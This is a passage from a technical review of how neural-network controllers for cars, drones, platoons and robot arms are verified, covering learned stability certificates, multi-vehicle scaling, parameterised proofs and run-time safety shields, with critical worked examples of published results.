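| Epidemic in 6 places | 6 | No | 8.3 s | 3.4 s | 21.8 s | Over 1 hour |
| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | No | 77 s | About 3 s | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |

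The robot arm took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model, although it has fewer than half as many variables. Its certificate had 3,010 regions, compared with 107 for the epidemic model. Its equations of motion are also more complicated, and its controller has 256 neurons. The number of state variables alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such certificates is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is a short proof that a certificate is wrong, but no known method can quickly confirm every correct one.

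They report that Hyperlyve certifies larger regions than competing tools, but the comparison is not quite fair. Their conditions require V to shrink inside a box, but don't require the system to stay in the box. In one of their test systems, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂, and the box allows both variables to reach 10. At the corner where both equal 10, x₁ rises at a rate of 90, so the system leaves the box immediately. The certificate by itself guarantees convergence only from a region {V < ρ} that lies wholly inside the box. Some of the competing tools certify a smaller region, but they prove that the system converges from it.

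In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) learns a different certificate, which shows that any two trajectories move closer together. The method replaces branch and bound with a quick calculation on one matrix for each piece of the state space. The calculation can miss valid certificates, and Davydov tested the method only on an inverted pendulum.

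A learned certificate saves engineers the work of finding an envelope, but it applies to only one controller on one plant. If they retrain the controller, they have to check the certificate again and may have to learn a new one. An envelope, once found, applies to every controller for that plant.

### Can machines write the proofs?

Language models may reduce the effort needed to produce an envelope. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. By comparison, experts had spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4. These results concern software, not vehicles, but a computer can also check proofs in differential dynamic logic, so KeYmaera X would reject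 a faulty one written by a model.

Some of the work on envelopes is already automatic. Teuber and colleagues mention CESAR, a program that synthesises control envelopes, as an alternative to proving one by hand or taking one from the literature. AI-written code has also helped check certificates, with the program Vibecheck solving every quadrotor problem.

The remaining work is stating the problem correctly. The paper by Teuber and colleagues prints the cruise-control invariant with "at least" where it needs "more than". If the gap exactly equals the braking distance, full braking reduces the gap to zero, which the specification forbids. The paper also switches the sign of the acceleration between its main text and its appendix. A theorem prover would catch the faulty invariant, because the proof would fail. It would not catch unrealistic assumptions, such as a car that brakes at ten times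 the acceleration of gravity or a car ahead that never brakes.

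## From one vehicle to many

The largest certificate in the Hyperlyve comparison covered ten state variables. Five cars in a line, with a gap and a speed each, have that many, and ten quadrotors like the one in the control competition would have 120. Researchers have tried to handle more vehicles by following only the decisions that can occur, by giving each vehicle its own small certificate, and by proving a property for a few vehicles that then holds for any number.

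### Why another vehicle costs more than another neuron

Each vehicle adds only its own state variables to the total, which was 200 for Jafarpour and colleagues' platoon. The number of pairs of vehicles that could collide grows faster. It is N(N − 1)/2 for N vehicles that move freely, or 44,850 for 300 vehicles.

The number of possible decision sequences grows fastest. Suppose each vehicle decides once per second whether to stay in its lane or change lanes. Over ten seconds, one vehicle has 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences. Two vehicles have 2^20, about a million, and three have 2^30, about a billion. Adding a vehicle can therefore multiply the number of cases by 1,024, or by more over a longer period, while adding a neuron at most doubles the number of cases in one pass through a network.

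As with ReLUs, the worst case is rare. Two cars half a kilometre apart do not need to react to each other, so most of the billion possible histories never happen.

### Following only the decisions that can happen

Verse, the library that Puthumanaillam and colleagues used for two aircraft, takes advantage of this. It moves a set of states forward in time and branches only when some state in the set would trigger an agent's decision rule. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the library on a laptop with up to seven agents. The analysis took 3.8 seconds for two cars on three straight lanes, 6.2 seconds for three cars, and 90 seconds for seven cars on five lanes. For drones steered by a neural network, it took 5.7 seconds with two drones and 12.2 seconds with three.

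These times are weaker evidence about groups of decision-makers than the agent counts suggest. In the three-car scenario, only one car reacts to the others, while the other two follow their lanes at constant speed. The analysis visited five combinations of decisions whether there were two cars or three, so the third car added no decisions to branch on.

Loose bounds can also create branches, because a larger computed set can trigger decisions that a tighter set would have ruled out. On a road network imported from a standard map format, Verse visited seven combinations for three cars and took 41 seconds. With a different method for bounding the cars' motion, it visited 49. That run took 2,003 seconds, partly because the method trains a neural network for every mode.

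Changing one line of code moves the three cars to another road, so the tool transfers easily, but the safety guarantee did not carry over. The cars were safe on straight lanes, whereas on curved lanes the analysis found a possible violation of the one-metre separation after the reacting car merged left.

A braking platoon is a better test of how the work grows with the number of vehicles, because every vehicle makes decisions. Each vehicle can cruise, brake or stand still, so N vehicles have 3^N combinations of these states. The leader brakes at the start, and each of the others brakes once a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. No vehicle may come within a metre of the one in front. Li, Braught and colleagues ran this problem in Verse and JuliaReach, one of the tools from the control competition.

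| Vehicles | Combinations Verse visited | Verse, time | Verse, smallest gap proved | JuliaReach, time | JuliaReach, smallest gap proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 11.13 m | 77.5 s | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 7.70 m | 242.6 s | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 4.26 m | 446.8 s | 11.97 m |

Verse visited few combinations, but its time still more than tripled with each vehicle. At that rate, ten vehicles would take about ten hours.

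The gap is the more serious problem. The smallest gap that Verse could prove shrank by about 3.4 metres with each additional vehicle. If that continues, the figure for five vehicles would be about 0.8 metres, and Verse could no longer prove the platoon safe, although the true gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. Verse describes the vehicles' states by boxes, which ignore how one vehicle's braking time depends on another's, so each vehicle inherits all the uncertainty of those ahead. JuliaReach keeps more of these links, and its bound hardly changes. (If 11.5 metres is the smallest gap in one of these scenarios, JuliaReach's bound there is slightly too high to be sound. The paper doesn't say which platoon size the figure belongs to.)

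JuliaReach is slower as a result, and it also needs a model that lists every combination in advance. For two cars changing lanes, that list had 11,025 entries (105 squared), and a third car of the same kind would bring it to about 1.2 million. Verse visited five combinations and finished in 5.6 seconds, while JuliaReach took 241 seconds.

Verse is also limited in modeling platoons because its agents can influence each other only by triggering decisions. It cannot express a controller that continuously adjusts a car's acceleration to the position of the car ahead, as adaptive cruise control does.

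### One certificate for the whole group

A certificate avoids branching over time, but one that covers the whole group depends on every vehicle's state variables. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tried this on a ring of up to eight agents. Agent i has one state variable, between −1 and 1, which changes at the rate

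x_i' = sin(x_i − x_{i+1}) + u_i,

where u_i is its command. Without control, the sine term pushes neighbours apart. The researchers trained a Lyapunov function and a controller for the whole ring, then measured how much of the state space lies in a region that the system never leaves.

| Agents | Share of the state space | Share filled by the largest ball that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 86.9% | 78.5% |
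| 4 | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 0.85% | 1.6% |

Most of the fall from 87 per cent to less than 1 per cent is due to geometry. The state space is a cube, regions of this kind tend to be round, and a ball fills a smaller share of a cube as the number of dimensions grows. The radius of a ball with the same volume as the region falls only from 1.05 to 0.93.

If the region for eight agents is roughly a ball, one agent can start up to about 0.9 from its target while the others are at theirs. If all eight are off by the same amount, each can start only up to about 0.33 away. This kind of group certificate is therefore weakest when many vehicles are disturbed at once, as when a gust hits a whole swarm.

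Wei and colleagues give no verification times for the ring. On their other systems, checking that the certificate shrinks took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 13 seconds for a cart-pole with four, about 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. The systems' equations also differ, so these times don't isolate the effect of adding state variables. But the researchers call large networked systems an open problem for their method.

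The ring becomes much easier if each agent gets its own certificate. Suppose every agent uses the simple rule u_i = −3x_i, and let V_i be its distance from zero, |x_i|. The sine term is never larger than |x_i| + |x_{i+1}|, so

V_i' ≤ −3V_i + V_i + V_{i+1} = −2V_i + V_{i+1}.

The agent furthest from zero has a neighbour that is no further away, so V_i' is at most −V_i and the agent moves back towards zero. The largest deviation in the ring therefore always shrinks, whether the ring has eight agents or 8,000, and the proof covers the entire cube. The proof needs commands as large as 3, so it would fail if the actuators were too weak to deliver them. Wei and colleagues state no command limits for their ring.

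### Trained on a few agents, tested on a thousand

A graph control barrier function applies the same idea to moving agents. The graph links each agent to those within sensing range. A neural network computes a barrier value for each agent from its own state and its neighbours' states. It uses the same weights for every agent, so the trained network can run on a group of any size. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) trained such a network on 16 agents. In simulations with more than 1,000 agents, over half still reached their goals without a collision, while the competing methods failed completely.

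That generalisation is impressive for a learned controller, but a success rate just above 50 per cent is far from a safety guarantee. The paper's theorem assumes that a valid barrier function exists. Training only reduces the number and size of violations in sampled situations, which doesn't establish that the resulting function is valid.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, developed a theory in which one valid function proves safety for a group of any size. They also flew a swarm of real drones that swapped positions and docked on a moving target, and their controller can use LiDAR readings instead of exact states. The trained network, which they call a "candidate" function, has not been verified. If it were, the theorem would guarantee safety for any number of drones. The flights only measure how well the unverified network performs.

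### A platoon of three and a platoon of 300

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, criticise GCBF+ for lacking formal verification and add a verifier. Their main example is a platoon with one leader and three followers. Follower i has a gap s_i to the vehicle ahead and a speed v_i, with

s_i' = v_{i−1} − v_i and v_i' = u_i,

and a neural network chooses the acceleration u_i, up to 5 metres per second squared either way.

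Each follower gets a Lyapunov function V_i and a barrier function h_i, both neural networks. They must satisfy

V_i' ≤ Σ λ_ij V_j and h_i' ≥ Σ μ_ij h_j,

where the sums run over the vehicle itself and its neighbours. The ring inequality has this form, with λ equal to −2 for the agent itself and 1 for its neighbour. For safety, it is enough that every μ between different vehicles is zero or positive. If one vehicle's h drops to zero while the others are still at or above zero, the right-hand side can't be negative, so h falls no further. Convergence needs more. The λ between different vehicles must also be zero or positive, and all eigenvalues of the matrix of λ values must have negative real parts. Otherwise the vehicles might keep passing disturbances to each other faster than they can absorb them.

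Training starts from 30,000 sampled pairs of states. The verifier Marabou then checks the conditions separately for each vehicle. If it finds a state that violates them, the program adds 20 slightly altered copies of that state to the training data and trains again, for up to 100 rounds.

| Followers | Train and verify from scratch | Reuse the result for three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2,223 s | 2,223 s |
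| 6 | 7,207 s | Not listed |
| 30 | Did not finish | 2,223 s |
| 300 | Did not finish | 2,223 s |

The right-hand column lists the same measurement three times. Nobody trained or verified anything for 30 or 300 followers, and the paper reports no simulations of platoons that long. The claim about 300 vehicles therefore depends entirely on a theorem about when a result carries over.

According to that theorem, a result verified for one system also holds for a second if each vehicle in the second matches a vehicle in the first. Matching vehicles must have the same equations of motion, and their neighbours must match too. Each vehicle in the second system then uses its counterpart's controller and certificates. This is guarantee transfer in the strict sense, and the condition seems reasonable for a line of identical cars.

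But the definition also requires the matching to be one-to-one, and 300 vehicles can't be matched one-to-one with three. As printed, the theorem shows that a result for 300 vehicles would hold for three of them if those three had no neighbours among the rest. Zhou and colleagues use it to go from three to 300, which it doesn't cover.

One could try to fix this by letting many vehicles share a counterpart, so that every car in the middle of a long line uses the middle car's controller and certificates. If the verifier has covered every neighbourhood that occurs in the longer line, each vehicle's inequality and the barrier's safety guarantee carry over, but convergence isn't guaranteed. Suppose λ is −1.6 for the vehicle itself and 1 for the vehicles directly ahead and behind. With three vehicles, the largest eigenvalue is −0.19 and the certificate is valid. With four, it is +0.02 and the certificate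 fails, even though every vehicle still satisfies the same kind of inequality.

This can be avoided by making each vehicle's own λ larger in magnitude than the sum of its neighbours', as with −2 and 1 in the ring. The matrix then passes at any length. Zhou and colleagues list no values for λ, so a reader can't tell whether their platoon meets this stronger condition.

A platoon that eventually settles can still amplify a disturbance as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. If each vehicle brakes 2 per cent harder than the one ahead, the disturbance grows by about 6 per cent after three vehicles, which might go unnoticed. After 300 it would be about 380 times as large, far beyond what the brakes can deliver. Engineers call a platoon string stable if disturbances don't grow as they pass down the line. An earlier method from the same group verified string stability, but Zhou and colleagues note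 that it left out safety.

The proof also has a gap unrelated to the number of vehicles. The researchers trained networks to approximate the platoon's equations of motion, although these equations are simple enough to use directly. They measured the largest error on a grid of states and used it as a bound for all states. The error can be larger between grid points, so the proof needs an additional margin.

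### Lorries, newcomers and robots in the open

A repaired theorem would still cover only platoons in which the verifier has checked every neighbourhood, meaning a vehicle and its two direct neighbours. Adding a lorry with weaker brakes creates new neighbourhoods to check. Two types of vehicle can form eight different neighbourhoods, and five types can form 125. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the platoon, just as five kinds of segment were enough for a track of any length.

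The theory allows a vehicle's neighbours to change. This works for the Lyapunov functions, since losing a neighbour only removes a positive term from the bound. But the barrier function h takes the neighbours' states as inputs. When a car cuts in, one of those inputs jumps from one vehicle's state to another's, and h can jump from positive to negative. The proof shows only that h can't decrease continuously below zero, so it needs a separate argument for when the neighbours change. This problem doesn't arise in a platoon that keeps its order.

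Robots that move freely in a plane change neighbours all the time. The largest team Zhou and colleagues report testing had four robots, a leader and three followers, which drove past three fixed obstacles in a 30-second simulation. Each robot has three state variables, so a check of one robot and three neighbours involves twelve variables and has to cover every arrangement of the four robots. Wei and colleagues' check took 9.5 hours with only eight variables, although the two checks differ in other ways.

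### One proof for any number

Computer scientists call this general task parameterised verification. The aim is to prove a property for every number of agents, N, at once. Sometimes checking a few small cases is enough because the problem has a cutoff, a number c such that if the property holds for all groups of up to c agents, it also holds for all larger groups. In the example with λ = −1.6, three is not a cutoff, because three vehicles pass and four fail.

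Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for every number of agents N, even if each agent has only finitely many states and doesn't move. A row of simple agents can act as a computer's memory. Each agent stores one symbol, and the agents pass along a marker that shows where the computer is reading and writing. N agents can then run any program that needs at most N memory cells. The property that no agent ever enters a state called "finished" holds for every N exactly when the program never halts, which is the same obstacle as for hybrid automata with a stopwatch. For any single N the question is decidable, since there are only finitely many combinations of states to check.

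Cutoffs exist for more restricted groups. In *Reasoning about Rings* (1995), Emerson and Namjoshi studied identical processes that pass a token around a ring, where only the token's holder may use a shared resource. Checking rings of up to four processes is enough to prove that no two processes in a ring of any size use the resource at the same time. This result depends on the token carrying no information, because Suzuki had shown in 1988 that verifying rings of every size is undecidable if the token can carry a message.

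Kouvaros and Lomuscio used parameterised verification on robot swarms in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015). Their procedure determines whether agents that all follow the same simple protocol show a given behaviour once the swarm is large enough, and they applied it to an algorithm that keeps robots together. But the agents are finite-state machines, so the proof does not cover momentum, braking distance or a neural network's output.

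The most convincing proof for any number of cars is older than all the learned controllers in these studies. Loos, Platzer and Nistor, whose 2011 braking conditions allow for a leading car that brakes, proved that a street with any number of cars stays free of collisions, even as new cars enter the lane. A car that never hits the one directly ahead can't hit any car further up the lane, so a line of 300 cars has 299 pairs to check instead of 44,850. All these pairs obey the same condition, so one proof about two cars covers them all.

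This approach may also work for neural networks. If someone extended Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control envelope to a leading car that brakes, and checked a network against it, the result would cover every car in a line that uses the network, without training or verifying it on platoons of 30 or 300 cars. The guarantee would be narrower than the one Zhou and colleagues aim for, because it would rule out collisions but not ensure that the platoon settles at the desired gaps.

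### Late messages and other drivers

Most of this work assumes that information arrives instantly. In Zhou and colleagues' platoon, all vehicles share positions and speeds without delay, and the researchers leave delays and disturbances to future work. In the ring, the learned controller computes commands from the state of all eight agents at the same moment. If a braking signal from the car ahead arrives half a second late, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres before it can react.

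A proof can account for a delay if the delay has a known limit. The cruise-control envelope already allows for the time T between two decisions, and requiring larger gaps could allow for late messages in the same way. Verse can represent a sensor with a bounded error, and adding an error of half a metre to the three-car scenario raised the run time only from 6.2 to 7.8 seconds. A radio link that may drop out altogether has no limit on its delay. GCBF+ can avoid the radio link by using LiDAR, but this brings back the problem of missing rays, which made the racing car crash.

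Vehicles outside the group get even less attention. In Verse's three-car scenario and the two-aircraft study, these vehicles never react. Zhou and colleagues placed only stationary obstacles in front of their robots. In their platoon simulations, the leader varies its speed, sometimes following recorded traffic, but the theorem has no term for such outside disturbances.

Loos, Platzer and Nistor let new cars join the lane only if the gaps ahead of and behind them are large enough for every car to brake in time. A human driver who squeezes into a 20-metre gap at motorway speed doesn't check that condition, and may leave the platoon in a state where no controller can guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

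## Checking each manoeuvre while the vehicle or robot is running

Run-time assurance leaves the network unverified and checks each planned manoeuvre just before the vehicle carries it out. A small program, often called a shield or a safety filter, tests whether the vehicle could still get to safety afterwards. If not, the vehicle carries out a fallback that the program has already verified, such as braking to a stop. A proof completed before the vehicle drives would have to cover every situation it might meet, including another driver squeezing into a gap that is too small.

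### A stop in reserve

Suppose a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows by 4 metres per second every second. It covers 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.17 metres before the brakes act and 13.9²/(2 × 4) = 24.15 metres while braking, so it needs about 28.3 metres to stop. A parked lorry is 32 metres ahead, and the network proposes a new plan every quarter of a second.

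1. The network proposes to hold the speed. A quarter of a second later the lorry would be 28.5 metres away, and the car could still stop. The checker accepts the plan and stores the braking manoeuvre that would follow it.
2. The network proposes to hold the speed again. That would leave only 25.1 metres, so the checker rejects the plan.
3. The car carries out the stored manoeuvre and stops about 20 centimetres short of the lorry.

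If the network had proposed accelerating at 2 metres per second squared in the first step, the checker would have rejected that too. Stopping from the higher speed takes 30.2 metres, and only 28.5 would have remained.

The safety argument is an induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. From then on, it begins a manoeuvre only if a verified stop can follow, so it always has one available. The guarantee has no time limit because each stop ends in a state where the car can safely remain. A slow computation doesn't make the car unsafe, because it uses the stored stop if the check doesn't finish in time.

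If the vehicle ahead is moving, the car needs less room, because the other vehicle also covers some distance while it brakes. The required gap is the car's own stopping distance minus the other vehicle's braking distance. At equal speeds, the gap is 9.0 metres if the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Pek and Althoff used these values on a real car in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. But an ordinary car can brake about twice as hard, which would increase the required gap to 18.7 metres, so the guarantee depends on such assumptions being correct.

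The size of the network no longer matters, because the checker receives only a planned path or a command, which has the same form whether it comes from two neurons or from a model as large as OpenVLA. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verification doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. The guarantee therefore transfers from one controller to another on the same vehicle, as with control envelopes, but without any check of the network in advance. If the network is bad, the vehicle stays safe but isn't useful, because the fallback keeps interrupting the network.

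### From Simplex to a fighter aircraft

The idea is older than today's neural network controllers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces it to Simplex, a software design from about 20 years earlier. Simplex pairs an uncertified advanced controller with a simple backup certified to keep the system within a safe region. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the simplest form of the switching rule, which predicts the state one step ahead under the advanced controller's command, passes the command on if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise uses the backup's command.

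The safe set has to exclude states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time.

Designers can work out a formula for the safe set in advance, store a simple shape that lies inside it, or have the system compute a proof while it runs. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), formulas and stored shapes need little computation at runtime, but they can be too cautious and trigger the fallback when there is no danger.

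Run-time assurance has already saved a pilot's life. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the unverified controller was the pilot. One rescue doesn't show how rarely such a system intervenes needlessly, which matters just as much to the pilots who fly with it.

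### A car in Munich traffic

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried checking manoeuvres on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University while it was driving. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) then developed these checks for city traffic. An ordinary planner plans a path based on what other road users will most likely do. The checker computes everywhere those road users could be if they obey the traffic rules. It then finds the last point on the path from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety, and plans a fallback manoeuvre from there.

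In 2020, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested this approach in simulations built from test drives in Munich. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software calculated three to six seconds ahead and prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. It was fast enough because it used simplified models of other road users. These models allowed freer movement than real road users have, so the computed sets of possible movements still contained everything a real road user might do.

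In a companion study, Pek and Althoff put the checker in a BMW 7-series. In three test scenarios, a check took 13 to 26 milliseconds on a processor slowed to 1.2 gigahertz. For one test, they wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The BMW drove towards a foam dummy car at about 10 metres per second, and the fallback stopped it just in front of the dummy. In other tests, the BMW swerved around a vehicle that cut in and a pedestrian who stepped into its lane.

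The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, but these tested its planning and driving more than its perception. The vehicle that cut in existed only in the car's software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movement.

To find out how often the fallback would intervene, the researchers recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route and ran the checker on the recordings. Prediction and planning together took about 36 milliseconds per check. A car at 13.9 metres per second travels half a metre in that time. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 per cent) would have triggered the fallback.

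| Reason for the fallback | Failed checks | Justified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the map | 7 | No |

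The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so this is about four failed checks a minute, although several could belong to one event, as all seven map failures did. Slightly more than half of the failed checks were false alarms, and better rules, maps and software could remove many of them.

Pek and Althoff write that passengers wouldn't immediately notice even the longest false alarm, which would have slowed the car by 30 per cent in 1.75 seconds. At the drives' average speed, that is a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, which passengers and the driver behind would probably notice. The false-alarm rate also comes from a human's driving, and a learned planner could trigger the fallback more or less often.

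### A robot arm beside a person

The same group applied the idea to robot arms in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022). They simulated a six-jointed arm on a table where a person, animated from motion-capture recordings, was working. A learned controller chose a new target position five times a second. The shield checked the motion 250 times a second to make sure the arm could stop completely before the person could reach it. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds.

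The shield eliminated dangerous collisions with the person, which occurred in about 20 per cent of training episodes without it. Both versions of the arm eventually reached their targets in about 65 per cent of episodes. The person walked into the stationary arm in about 10 per cent of the shielded arm's episodes, and most of its other failures were timeouts because the person was blocking the way. In a second task, where the person always stood on the shortest path, only the shielded arm learned to go around.

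A robot that must stop before every possible contact gets little done next to a busy person. SARA shield, the program presented in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), therefore allows contact as long as the arm carries too little energy to injure the person. It also checks whether the arm could clamp a body part against a table or another part of the robot. The limit is 0.02 joules if a sharp edge could trap a hand and 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away. The arm's effective mass was about 4.3 kilograms at the point tested, so these limits correspond to speeds of 0.10 and 0.42 metres per second.

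Several rules were compared on recordings of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws. The table shows how much of its planned motion a robot with a blunt tool completed, relative to a robot with no shield.

| Rule | Motion completed | Time per check | Provably safe under the assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
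| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

A real Schunk arm completed 93.7 per cent of its motion with SARA shield and 55.9 per cent with the last-moment stop. These figures reflect how much interventions reduced the arm's motion, not how often they happened, so they aren't comparable with the BMW's 1.6 per cent.

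Thumm and colleagues also had the arm press against a force sensor, and no measurement exceeded the limits. A second test, in which the arm struck a pendulum, is weaker evidence. The pendulum's swing shows how much energy it received. By conservation of energy, the arm had at least that much, and more if the impact wasn't perfectly elastic, as the researchers suspect. Yet they argue that the arm can't have had more energy than the pendulum received.

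### What carried over

The induction works the same way for the car and the arm, and both verified a fallback by computing where others could be, but they needed different models. The car needed lanes, traffic rules and distances for braking and swerving. The arm needed a human body made of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), limits on how fast each part can move and, later, injury thresholds. This is method transfer, although Thumm and Althoff could reuse more from the group's earlier work on robot arms, including the fallback planner, the prediction of human movement and part of the code.

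There is also some evidence that such tools transfer between robots. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots working with people, includes the shield as a ready-made tool and notes that researchers have generalised it from arms to other robots. *X-Safe* (2026) presents a different safeguard that transfers between robot arms, but its guarantees are probabilistic and assume that the surroundings hardly move.

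Recent work also checks the decisions of much larger networks. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model to drive a simulated car. The model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of actions, such as "stop" combined with "stay in lane". The program translates each action and the traffic rules into logical formulas, computes the set of states the car could reach while obeying them, and picks the highest-ranked action for which this set never becomes empty. If no action qualifies, or the model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe path.

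The computed set is an over-approximation, so the action is certainly impossible if the set is empty, but a safe path may not exist even if it isn't. The guarantee therefore depends on the planner finding an actual path inside the set or, if it finds none, on the fail-safe path.

### When stopping isn't safe

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four fallbacks for a robot to try in order when it finds no acceptable action: stop, back up to an earlier state, plan again, and ask a human to take over. An aircraft can't do the first two. The F-16 could avoid the ground by pulling up because the ground doesn't move, but another aircraft does. Julian and Kochenderfer could give no guarantee against an intruder as agile as the aircraft it approaches. The same problem would apply to a run-time checker, because it would have no fallback manoeuvre.

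Even a car can't stop safely everywhere, for example on a railway crossing. It may also have less grip than the checker assumes. On ice that limits deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the car in the braking example would need about 101 metres to stop, instead of 28.

Some checkers are too cautious because they check the fallback rather than the plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkers, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding checks whether the vehicle can follow its controller for one more step and then switch to the fallback. At the entrance to a junction, the fallback could stop the car in the middle, so the checker would not let it enter. Gatekeeper also tries later switching times, so it could accept a plan to cross the junction and stop on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets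 the controller act wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes elsewhere too.

Crowds make this checking harder. The car in the braking example takes 3.8 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers about 7.5 metres in that time. If the checker assumed pedestrians could walk in any direction, the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. Pek and Althoff largely avoid this by assuming that people obey the traffic rules, with some adjustment once a person breaks them. They therefore guarantee only that the car won't cause an accident, not that it won't hit anyone. For example, a child who runs into the road may be legally at fault, but most people would still want the car to have slowed down.

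A vehicle can also stay safe but fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checkers mostly examine local safety, and proposes also testing whether the vehicle can still finish its route after a command. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often the fallback intervenes, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful.

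### Does this only move the problem to perception?

The strongest objection is that these checks depend on reliable perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Thumm and colleagues assume a known limit on the error in the person's measured position, which they achieved with a motion-tracking system. Neither assumption would have held for the Apollo car that failed to detect a pedestrian for at least a second. At 13.9 metres per second, a car covers almost half its stopping distance in that time. Checking manoeuvres while the car is running allows the planner to be left unverified, but this may avoid only the easier half of the problem, because the network that recognises pedestrians is usually the largest and hardest to verify.

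*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a shield to a robot arm controlled by the same kind of model as OpenVLA. One learned model identifies the hazard, another finds it in the image, and a depth measurement gives its position. In simulation, the shield reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent and raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 29 to 50 per cent. This is a large improvement, but Thumm and Althoff's simulation, where the shield was given the person's position, had no dangerous collisions. Perception may not explain all of the difference, since the tasks and shields also differed.

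Defenders can reply that proofs made in advance also depend on perception, as the racing car showed. A checker also needs less information from its sensors than a driver does. It only has to identify space that is certainly free and can treat everything else as occupied, without distinguishing a cyclist from a pushchair. If the car in the braking example could see only 20 metres ahead, the checker would limit it to about 11.5 metres per second. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies similar reasoning to road users hidden from view, letting the car proceed only if it has a safe fallback for every position they could reach. The checker can also use separate sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that layers of protection rely on partly independent evidence, so that one fault doesn't make them all fail.

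This reply is convincing for a factory, where the owner can install light curtains or motion tracking and control who comes in. It is weaker on a public road, because "certainly free" is a judgement based on sensor data. The racing car's LiDAR lost rays on reflective walls, and a checker using the same readings would have approved the plan that led to the crash. Treating every missing ray as a possible wall would prevent such crashes, but the car might then stop at every reflective surface in the hallway.
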